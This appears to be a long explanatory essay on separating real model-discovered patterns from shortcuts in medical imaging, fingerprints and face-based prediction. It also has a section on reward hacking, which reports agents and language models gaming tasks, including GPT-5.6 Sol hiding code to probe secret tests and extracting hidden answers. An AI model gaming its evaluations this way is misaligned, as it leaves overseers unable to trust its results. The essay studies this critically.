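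Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling deliberately trained models to predict things no doctor would look for in a knee X-ray: whether the patient abstained from refried beans or from beer. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of worn knee joints. ZME Science reports that the models were 63% accurate for beans and 73% for beer, and that the results were statistically significant. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don’t*, a statement from the hospital system that led the study, explains that such models often rely on differences in X-ray equipment or on markers of the clinical site. Identifying the clinic could help a model because diets vary from place to place. Beer drinkers may also differ from abstainers in age, sex and weight, which can affect a knee, but in either case a doctor could not diagnose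 beer drinking from a knee.

The team had little success removing these cues. Hill says that if you prevent a model from learning one cue, it learns another it had previously ignored, and that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) stress in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that researchers need to prepare X-ray images carefully for this kind of work.

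### Predictive patterns that look like noise

Some features that people can't see are real patterns rather than shortcuts. Some of the best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations work because they use real patterns in the data.

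The main experiment starts with an ordinary photograph, such as one of a dog. Software changes it slightly until a trained model classifies it as a cat, although it still looks like a dog to a person. The altered picture then goes into a new training set with the label "cat". The whole set is made of such pictures, so nearly every label looks wrong to a person. Yet a second model trained on this set classifies many ordinary photographs correctly. It could not have learned to do that from the animals' outlines, so it must have learned from the small changes.

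*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the training set. In one, the new labels were random, so the visible animal gave no information about them. In the other, the visible animal was misleading. For example, if every dog is relabeled "cat", a model that relies on outlines will call ordinary dogs cats. In both versions, the second model could learn from the small changes.

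Ilyas and colleagues call such features non-robust, meaning that they predict well but a small change can destroy them. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose each pixel is on average 0.02 units brighter than a reference value in cat pictures and 0.02 units darker in dog pictures, with random variation of about one unit. If the pixels vary independently, a model that adds up $n$ of them and checks the sign of the total is right with probability

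$$\Phi(0.02\sqrt{n})$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For one pixel this is 50.8%, hardly better than a coin toss. For 10,000 pixels it is 97.7%. Darkening every pixel of a cat picture by 0.04 units makes its total look like a dog's, and the model is then wrong 97.7% of the time. A person would notice neither the original pattern nor the change, because both are tiny compared with the random variation.

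In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed non-robust features from the training images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that the resulting models were harder to fool but less accurate on natural images. Models therefore lose useful information if they have to ignore everything that people can't see.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some adversarial examples are "adversarial bugs", which use no feature of the data and are only blind spots of one particular trained model. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* cites experiments in which people did much better than chance at guessing which label a computer had given to an adversarial image, so some of the patterns are at least partly visible to people.

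The experiment doesn't show whether a feature belongs to cats or to the way people photograph them. If the cat pictures in a collection came mostly from phones and the dog pictures from better cameras, sensor noise would also predict the labels on new pictures from that collection. The same question applies to medical predictors, but researchers can follow patients to see what happens to them.

### Following patients over time

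An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The test is cheap and routine, but doctors normally use an ultrasound scan to measure how strongly the heart pumps. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) tried to detect weak pumping from the ECG alone. They trained a neural network on data from 44,959 Mayo Clinic patients who had had both tests. The network was trained to identify patients with an ejection fraction of 35% or less, meaning that each beat pumps out at most 35% of the blood in the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber.

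On another 52,870 patients, the network's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.93. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network flagged 86.3% of the patients with weak pumping and did not flag 85.7% of the others.

Those rates still produce many false alarms. According to Attia and colleagues, 3–6% of the general population has weak pumping without symptoms. If 300 of 10,000 people screened have the condition, the network would flag 259 of them, along with 1,387 of the other 9,700. About 84% of the people flagged would have a normal ultrasound.

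Attia and colleagues also found that, among people whose hearts pumped normally at the start, those the network had flagged later developed weak pumping at 4.1 times the rate of those it had not flagged (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). The network was trained only on labels of each patient's current condition, so a feature that merely matched errors in those labels would be unlikely to predict later illness.

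A shortcut could still pass this test if it marked people at higher risk. Suppose the cardiac ward has its own ECG machine. Its patients are more likely to have weak pumping now and to develop it later, so a network that recognized the machine would seem to predict disease. Data from other places help rule this out. *Applications, challenges and future directions of artificial intelligence in cardio‐oncology* reports that the algorithm performed robustly in two further groups of patients and that the same research group later used it in a randomized clinical trial. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Predicts Left Ventricular Dysfunction and Future Cardiovascular Outcomes*, report a similar finding from a hospital in Taipei.

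Another check is whether the model predicts something it was not trained to predict. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography Model for Left Ventricular Systolic and Diastolic Dysfunction* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECG models for detecting poor heart function also predicted which patients with a normal rhythm would develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Labels about heart function contain no direct information about a later change of rhythm, so the pattern is less likely to be a quirk of the labelling. Several of the paper's authors work for Medical AI, a company in Seoul. Attia and colleagues had no industry support, but Mayo Clinic has licensed their technology to a stethoscope maker, and the clinic and four of the researchers may profit.

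*Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a 2026 review, says the network may be detecting disease before an ultrasound scan can. The evidence fits that explanation well, but the ECG might also contain a more general sign of poor health that precedes several heart problems. Either pattern would be real and useful for screening, though a doctor would treat the two differently.

### Removing the suspected feature

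The knee X-rays from which a model "predicted" beer drinking had earlier supported a more serious claim. Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old research on white British populations. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from something in the knee that the scale doesn't measure.

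In 2021 a team of American computer scientists and economists tested the second possibility. They trained a network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, with the patient's own pain score as its main target, so the network could learn features that radiologists don't grade. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, the average gap in pain between Black patients and the rest was as follows:

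| Patients compared | Gap in pain score |
|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points |
| Patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade | 9.7 points |
| Patients with the same score from the network | 6.1 points |

The grade accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's score for 43%. Neither predicts one person's pain well, since the network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain between patients and the grade explained 10%.

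The network could have used race as a shortcut. If it recognized Black patients from their X-rays and simply predicted more pain for them, it would account for much of the gap without having found anything in the knee. The team therefore tested the score among patients of the same race. It still predicted pain better than the grade did, so it must contain something besides race. However, the score could combine a real sign of damage with a guess about race, in which case only part of the 43% would come from the knee.

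In a further experiment, the team retrained the network without any Black patients, so that it could not learn how much more pain they reported. This network reduced the gap 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Networks trained on diverse samples of the same size reduced it 4.9 times as much as the grade, on average. The team concluded that diverse data help a network learn the right features. The difference would also be expected if the networks trained on diverse samples had partly used race as a shortcut. On that more cautious reading, the features of the knee account for roughly a fifth of the gap, still about twice what the grade explains.

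Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose network score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. Among patients who would not qualify for surgery under the usual criteria, a worse score went with more painkiller use, which the network had not been trained to predict.

Using the network's score in place of the grade would raise the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for joint replacement from 11% to 22%. The team calls this analysis speculative because nobody has observed whether those patients would benefit. They also could not say which features of the knee the network used, and they wanted tests in independent populations.

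Such tests matter more because the bean and beer models used X-rays from the same source. If patients at one clinic report more pain than those at another, any cue that identifies the clinic would also help predict pain. The pain team found no evidence that their network depended on a single recruitment site. This supports their result, but Hill's experience suggests that ruling out one cue can leave others.

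Researchers can also cover part of an image and see whether the model still works. If it can diagnose a lung disease with the lungs blacked out, it is using something other than the lungs. *Mask of Truth* reports that this method gave strong evidence of such shortcuts in chest X-rays. It showed no sign of a shortcut for glaucoma, an eye disease, but the paper warns that a model can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature. Heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, have the same weakness. *RoentMod* instead alters chest X-rays synthetically to find and correct shortcuts.

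### Prints from different fingers

Forensic examiners match a fingerprint to another print of the same finger. They have generally assumed that prints from different fingers can't be matched, even if they belong to one person. Guo, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling intra-person fingerprint similarity via deep contrastive learning*, tested this with a network that converts each print into a list of 512 numbers. Training used three prints at a time: a reference $a$, a print $p$ from another finger of the same person, and a print $n$ from somebody else. The network's penalty was

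$$L = \max\{d(a,p) - d(a,n) + 0.2,\; 0\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two lists. If the same person's prints are 0.5 apart and the stranger's print is 0.6 away, the penalty is 0.1. It disappears once the stranger's print is at least 0.2 farther away than the other one.

The team pretrained the network on synthetic fingerprints, then trained it on 53,315 real ones from 927 people. Dirt on a sensor or the pressure of a hand could make two prints from one session look alike, so the team paired prints from the same person only if they came from different sessions or devices. Each training example contained three prints from the same dataset, because otherwise the network could have learned to compare image backgrounds.

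The team tested the network on 133 people it had not trained on. Of these, 23 came from a dataset that the team had not used in training, after the team removed one person who also appeared in another dataset. The similarity was weaker in this separate dataset than in the others but still clear. The paper reports confidence above 99.99%, but its statistical test counts pairs of prints, and many pairs came from the same few people. The result on the separate dataset is more convincing than that percentage.

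Guo and colleagues also did more than the knee studies to identify the feature. Their network did almost as well on prints reduced to plain ridge patterns, without background or shading, and on maps showing only the direction of the ridges. It barely beat guessing on maps of minutiae, the points where ridges end or branch, although examiners rely on these to match prints of the same finger. These results give other researchers a hypothesis about ridge direction that they can test without the network.

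Evarts (2024), in *AI Discovers That Not Every Fingerprint Is Unique*, a Columbia University announcement, reports that a forensics journal rejected the paper on the grounds that "It is well known that every fingerprint is unique". A more general journal also rejected it. Hod Lipson, a co-author, appealed, and *Science Advances* eventually published it.

The first reviewer's objection does not answer the claim, because two prints can be unique and still resemble each other, just as brothers can look alike without having identical faces. The announcement's title makes a similar mistake, since the study found no two fingers with the same print. The resemblance was not completely unexpected, because earlier research that Guo and colleagues cite suggested that genes partly determine fingerprint patterns.

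Evarts gives the accuracy for a single pair as 77%. If mistakes are equally common in both directions, comparing one print with prints from 1,000 suspects would leave about 230 innocent people on the list, and there would be a 23% chance of missing the right person. Using several prints improves the accuracy, and Guo and colleagues estimate that investigators could narrow 1,000 suspects to about 40. They say the system is not suitable as deciding evidence in court. All three of their test sets came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so the result would be stronger if it held in an independent test on prints from another source.

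### Race in medical images

Radiologists have widely believed that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) that standard neural networks can. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. Each of their three main collections held more than 220,000 chest X-rays. When they trained a network on one collection and tested it on another, the AUC for recognizing Black patients was between 0.96 and 0.98.

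They then looked for an explanation in known differences between groups of patients. None of the information they tried came close to the X-rays:

| Information available to the model | Highest AUC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.99 |

Differences in equipment didn't explain the result either, since networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital location also performed well. In most cases, the networks were almost as accurate with one ninth of the picture. They still recognized race when the researchers filtered the images until radiologists could no longer tell that they were X-rays. However, disease may contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest, because the AUC was 0.75 after training on data with the same mix of diseases in each group.

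Not every study has found such a strong signal. Gichoya and colleagues cite an earlier study of chest X-rays from 1,296 patients that reached an AUC of only 0.66, and they suggest that its training method may have lowered the figure. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Models predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggested that the models predicted race indirectly, by predicting other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

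*Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so the signal is not confined to images. It may therefore be a mixture of many small differences in health, body and treatment. Gichoya and colleagues tested the differences they had data on and accept that a combination of these and others could be partly responsible. There is strong evidence that networks can recognize self-reported race from chest X-rays, but the source of the signal remains unknown.

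The finding's implications for diagnosis are also disputed. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that medical models appear to use race in ways that lead to different health outcomes. However, in their own experiments they trained networks to predict race, which doesn't show that a network trained to detect pneumonia uses race. For the claim about outcomes, they rely on earlier studies, which found that diagnostic models were less accurate for some groups.

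A direct test would change the racial information in an X-ray, leave the signs of disease alone, and see whether the diagnosis changed. Nobody can do this reliably without knowing where that information is. Removing race from the images to make a model "colourblind" is difficult for the same reason. Gichoya and colleagues instead recommend comparing a model's performance across racial groups, which can be done without locating that information but requires hospitals to record patients' race.

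### Choosing among the tests

Each of these tests excludes some explanations and leaves others:

| Test | What it can exclude | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals or devices | A marker, machine or habit found in one place | A proxy common to all the places, such as age |
| Removing a suspected feature | That feature, if the removal is complete | Any cue that nobody thought of |
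| Following cases over time | A feature that only matches errors in the original labels | A sign of general ill health, or of a ward with high-risk patients |
| Predicting an outcome outside the training | A quirk in how people labelled one condition | A cause common to both outcomes |

The tests are most useful in combination, since a machine found only on one hospital's cardiac ward can pass the third but should fail the first. How many of them a pattern needs to pass depends on how plausible it was to begin with. Suppose that a real pattern passes any one test 90% of the time and a shortcut passes it 20% of the time. Each pass then multiplies the odds that the pattern is real by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5:

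| Probability before testing | After one pass | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 90% | 98% |
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 48% |

The calculation assumes that the tests fail independently. If a model uses age as a shortcut, it may pass all three tests because older patients are sicker everywhere, and the true probability will be lower than the one in the table.

Before testing, a reviewer might reasonably give a 30% probability to an ECG containing an early sign of heart disease, and far below 1% to a knee X-ray showing whether someone eats beans. Hill is right that the burden of proof rises when researchers use models to look for new patterns in medicine, because models can find so many implausible ones. But the starting probability should not be zero. The forensics journal treated similarity between prints from different fingers of the same person as impossible, so no number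 of successful tests could have changed its decision.

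## When does a surprising success exploit a flaw in the task?

A model that relies on a shortcut has learned something misleading from its training data. Systems that act, such as game-playing programs and coding agents, can also score well by exploiting a flaw in the task itself, which is called reward hacking. The result may look like a breakthrough because an exploit can score higher than a legitimate solution.

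### Faulty scores and missing rules

The flaw can be in the score or in the environment, meaning the game, simulator or machine that the system acts on. Researchers who built a benchmark from the video game StarCraft II encountered both kinds of flaw, as two of them recount in the collection by Dharna and colleagues. In the benchmark, a team of agents fights a battle, and each agent controls one unit.

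The score rewarded every point of damage to the enemy, including damage to shields, but some enemy units can regenerate their shields. The agents learned to spare these units, let the shields recover and damage them again. If a unit has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, destroying it at once earns 150 points. Stripping its shield ten times, letting it recover each time, and then destroying the unit earns 650.

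In experiments without the damage rewards, the agents' results improved and training seemed to be going well. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw the agents running out of the area in which the benchmark controlled them. There, StarCraft's built-in program took over the units and fought competently. The score was reasonable here, but the environment let the agents win without doing the fighting themselves.

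How Dharna and colleagues class an exploit depends partly on how it was fixed. In this case, the researchers changed the environment so that the built-in program could no longer step in. If they had instead deducted points for leaving the area, the exploit would have counted as a problem with the score.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a score may track the real goal well until a system optimizes it strongly. In one boat-racing game, researchers assumed that points would reflect progress towards the finish. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent scored 20% more than human players on average.

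Strong optimization involves more attempts, which can turn up a rare exploit as well as a rare correct answer. If a flawed verifier scores the exploit highest, the search returns it as the best result.

### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack is a computer game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Researchers use a version of it to train agents, and one of its hardest tasks is to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent gets a reward only when it finds the Oracle, so an agent that starts with random moves has almost nothing to learn from. Nobody had reported meaningful progress on the task without recordings of human play.

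Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second reward based on a language model's knowledge of the game. They showed Llama 2 pairs of short messages from the game, such as "The door opens", and asked which one suggested more progress. From its answers they trained a program to score any message. The agent's total reward, in slightly different letters, was

$$R = \alpha_1\,\frac{s(m)}{N(m)^3} + \alpha_2\,r$$

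where $s(m)$ is the score of the message on the screen, $N(m)$ is how often that message has appeared in the current game, $r$ is the reward from the task, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are weights. Messages with below-median scores earned nothing. The division by $N(m)^3$ guards against one obvious exploit, since a message earns only an eighth as much the second time as the first.

The agent succeeded in about 30% of games according to Klissarov and colleagues, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. Either figure looked like a breakthrough. Klissarov and colleagues then examined what the agent did in its games, and found that it almost never left the first level of the dungeon. It succeeded as follows:

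1. It stayed alive for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other, randomly chosen characters.
3. It approached another monster but did not attack, although it would normally have fought.
4. If it survived long enough, the monster's appearance eventually changed to that of the Oracle. The software checked only whether a nearby character looked like the Oracle, so it recorded a success.

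The blog post *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* describes this as hacking the sensor that the reward depends on. The success rate could not have revealed the exploit, because the software counted a hallucinated Oracle as a real one. Recording the deepest level the agent reached would have been enough to raise suspicion.

An agent trained only on the task's own reward did not find the exploit. The agent that found it was also trained on a reward based on a language model's preferences, from which it learned to fight and survive long enough for a yellow mold to appear. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own but their sum did not.

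The exploit also depended on the wording of the request to Llama 2. When Klissarov and colleagues asked for the same comparisons in different words, the agent instead learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle. If they had used that wording first, they might never have found the flaw. A training run without an exploit is therefore only weak evidence that a task is sound.

The researchers then changed the task so that finding the Oracle counted only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still succeeded, though less often. This lower rate is a better measure of the method's ability, and it shows that the flaw in the task explained only part of the original success.

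### A controller that strained the machine

A tokamak is an experimental fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, in place. The one at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne has 19 coils. According to Google DeepMind (2022), existing systems need a separate controller for each coil. Its researchers instead trained a single neural network to control all the coils from the sensor readings.

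Martin Riedmiller, who led the research, recalls in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the physicists had spent years refining their own controllers. They were in awe when the first trained network kept a plasma stable for two seconds, which they had thought impossible.

The network had used coils meant for a different purpose, which kept the plasma stable but put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy, but asked the team not to use it again because they feared it would eventually break something. The team removed those coils from the network's options and retrained it, and the new version controlled the plasma without the strain.

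Unlike the NetHack agent, this network had achieved what its score was meant to measure. The plasma was stable, so the network had found a real relationship between the coils and the plasma. Its strategy was unacceptable because it strained the coils, and the objective didn't include strain. Any engineer at the centre would have known not to use the coils that way, which is probably why nobody had written the rule down.

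The two cases also differ in who could have spotted the problem. Anyone who knew the aim of the NetHack task could see that an agent on the first level had not reached the Oracle. A person watching the plasma would have seen only a success, and a reviewer had to know what the coils were for and how much strain the machine could take to recognize the fault.

### When another model is the judge

People can't watch every run, and a system can also learn to exploit their judgement. In one experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, people watched video clips of a robot claw and judged whether it was grasping an object. The system learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that helped the judges see depth.

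When there are many outputs to review, developers often use a language model as the judge. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes one such system, ACES, which produces varied programming puzzles. ACES gives a language model, the generator, a combination of skills that the next puzzle should require, such as recursion and geometry. A second model, the labeler, classifies the finished puzzle by which of 20 skills it actually needs, and ACES stores the puzzle under that combination. ACES then gives the generator stored puzzles as examples.

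In preliminary experiments, the generator often wrote simple, generic puzzles but listed the requested skills in their descriptions. The labeler relied on those descriptions, so ACES filed easy puzzles under rare combinations of skills. Because those combinations had few other puzzles, ACES picked the mislabeled ones as examples too often. Their misleading descriptions spread to later puzzles, and the collection seemed far more varied than it was.

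Dharna and colleagues call this lying, but it can happen without any intention to deceive. A model asked for a puzzle about recursion may well write "recursion" in the description even if the code doesn't use it. ACES then favoured the puzzles with false descriptions because they filled gaps in its archive.

Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by having a model write each description separately, without seeing which skills the generator had been asked for. The labeler still reads the description along with the puzzle and a solution. In the account by Dharna and colleagues, the labeler sees only the code. Either fix stops the generator from passing the requested skills directly to the labeler.

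ACES measures difficulty in a way that is harder to exploit. Another model tries to solve each puzzle 50 times, and a computer runs the answers to see whether they work. Puzzles it never solves are discarded, and the rest score higher the less often it succeeds. Pourcel and colleagues point out a loophole, though they never saw a model use it. A puzzle could give every answer a one-in-50 chance of being accepted, regardless of its content. The model would then have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, and if it succeeded exactly once, the puzzle would score 98 out of 100 for difficulty. Checks that run code can also be exploited, as when some of FunSearch's programs altered the stored answer that its evaluator used for comparison.

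### Three results from one test

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit research group, gives models software tasks and estimates a "50% time horizon". This is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the model can run.

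In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

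The estimated time horizon depends mainly on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The way cheating is counted can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four attempts are left out, since three of the remaining six succeeded. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so the estimate would be below 20 hours in the first case, above it in the second and exactly 20 hours in the third.

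Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure, METR's usual practice, assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, but it may not have tried. Leaving the attempts out avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Even 11.3 hours could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success.

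Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results OpenAI shared that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

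METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, since it suggests OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR would worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it rather than stopped doing it.

### How often it happens

*AI Finds A Way*, the collection by Dharna and colleagues, is good evidence that reward hacking happens in many kinds of system, with examples from games, robotics, image translation, electronics and language models. The researchers mostly came across the behaviour while studying something else.

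The 26 chosen stories can't show how often reward hacking happens, because nobody knows how many comparable experiments went as planned. They also can't establish the paper's claim that language models "supercharge" these failures, which would require comparing failure rates on similar tasks with and without language models. Some details, such as the NetHack success rate and the repair to ACES, differ from the original papers, which are the better source for exact figures.

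Measuring how often agents cheat requires a fixed set of tasks and a reliable way to recognize cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark that gives coding agents tests that contradict their instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a list in alphabetical order while a test requires reverse order. An agent can pass all of a task's tests only by breaking a rule, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate. Testers don't have to judge each attempt the way METR did. However, the rate applies to tasks with no honest solution, and an agent may behave differently when it could succeed honestly.

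Rates from ordinary use can be much lower. The "calculator hacking" that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4 occurred in about one in 2,800 real conversations. This is one narrow behaviour in one model, so its rate is weak evidence about reward hacking in general. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions affect how often a model cheats. A rate is therefore informative only together with the tasks and instructions that produced it.

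### Learning from an exploit

An exploit can be useful even if its result is worthless, because it shows where the task differs from what its designers meant. The hallucinated Oracle showed Klissarov and colleagues which condition to add. The tokamak team learned about a limit on the coils before the strategy broke anything.

Fixing one flaw often exposes the next. In another project that Dharna and colleagues describe, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. At first the playground had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the hiders learned to force ramps through the enclosing wall by pushing them into a corner at a certain angle, so the seekers could no longer use them. The seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because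 the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. Each exploit resulted from a different error, and the researchers would have struggled to find all three by reading the code. This is why Dharna and colleagues advise against fully trusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

Occasionally an exploit is also a discovery. In a 2002 study, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, to build an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. They left out the capacitors that normally set the frequency and aimed for 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50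 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to pass. The circuit was useless as an oscillator, but the algorithm had built a radio receiver from parts nobody had intended for one.

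## How can a pattern held in a model be put into terms people understand?

Researchers needed only an oscilloscope to explain the circuit that had become a radio receiver, but most trained networks are harder to explain. The team whose network predicted knee pain better than the standard grade couldn't identify which features of the knee the network used, so doctors can't learn to look for them.

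Naming a pattern also makes it easier to test elsewhere. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, give the example that skin colour affects whether judges jail defendants. People who understand this idea can ask whether skin colour also affects what the police do, and whether that effect weakens at night, when colour is harder to see. A list of the defendants most likely to go to jail would not suggest these questions.

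One simple approach is to look at the cases a model gets right and existing theory gets wrong. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) recounts how the economists Fudenberg and Liang did this in 2019 for simple strategic games. This approach is much harder with photographs of faces, because any two faces differ in many ways unrelated to the prediction.

### Changing a face until the prediction changes

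Ludwig and Mullainathan studied hearings in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, in which a judge decides whether a defendant awaits trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or face another arrest. The researchers trained a neural network on 22,696 cases to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot. The network predicts what judges do, so its predictions aren't evidence of how dangerous anyone is.

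On other cases, the network's AUC was only 0.625, but the quarter of defendants with the highest scores went to jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The gap in jailing rates between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. Features that researchers already knew about, such as age, race and how trustworthy a face looks, explained 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. When the researchers paid people to guess which of two similar defendants a judge had jailed, they were right only 51.4% of the time.

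A heat map of the important pixels didn't help. In a trial with a network that predicts age, the map highlighted almost the whole face, and such a map doesn't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction. Ludwig and Mullainathan instead used this procedure:

1. Train a second network to generate realistic mug shots. If software changes pixels freely to raise a prediction, the picture soon stops looking like a face.
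2. Start from a generated face and change it in small steps to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention. In one pair, the chance was 13% for one version and 41% for the other.
3. Show such pairs to people outside the research team, let them guess which face has the higher prediction, and tell them whether they were right. Then ask them to describe the difference.
4. Ask other people to rate real mug shots for the feature that the first group named, and compare the ratings with the network's predictions and the judges' decisions.
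5. Repeat the procedure with pairs that differ as little as possible in that feature.

The researchers first tried the method on age, where they knew the answer. People picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

For detention, 54 people began with accuracy close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them mentioned how well groomed the person was. In the second round, about 22% of comments mentioned how heavy or full the face was. Defendants with well-groomed or heavy faces were less likely to go to jail.

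The researchers asked outsiders to name the differences because they might have read their own ideas into the pictures if they had done it themselves. People who had seen mostly different pairs still named grooming about as often, so the answer didn't depend on a few odd images.

A total of 343 people then rated more than 32,000 mug shots for grooming, and a separate exercise collected ratings for heavy faces. On the 9,604 cases that the researchers used for checking, the share of variation that each feature explained was as follows:

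| Used to explain | Network's predictions | Judges' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Heavy face | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Both, with all the known features | 27% | 2.2% |
| The network's prediction | – | 3.3% |

The numbers in the last column are small partly because judges' decisions depend on much that a photograph can't show. The average detention rate was 23.3%. It was 2.0 percentage points lower for defendants who were better groomed by one standard deviation (a typical difference), and 2.8 points lower for those whose faces were heavier by the same measure. When the analysis included all the other measured features, the figure for grooming fell by about half and just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The figure for heaviness hardly changed, so the evidence for heaviness is stronger.

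Both features seem to have been new to people who work with defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base their decisions on, and nobody mentioned anything about appearance except race. After looking at mug shots, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face.

The researchers also left 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the paper, and the main findings held up in those cases. These are still correlations, and a well-groomed defendant may differ from others in ways a judge can legitimately consider. In a separate experiment, volunteers played the judge and saw faces that software had randomly altered. They were more likely to jail defendants with less groomed or less heavy faces. This is evidence that those features affected the volunteers' decisions, but the decisions were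 hypothetical.

The method can name a feature only if the generator can draw it in a face and people already have a concept for it. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that the method can't produce a wholly new concept. It would probably also miss the faint pixel patterns behind adversarial examples, which people can't see. About 73% of the variation in the network's predictions remains unexplained. Some of that is prediction error, and some may come from features that nobody has named.

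### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

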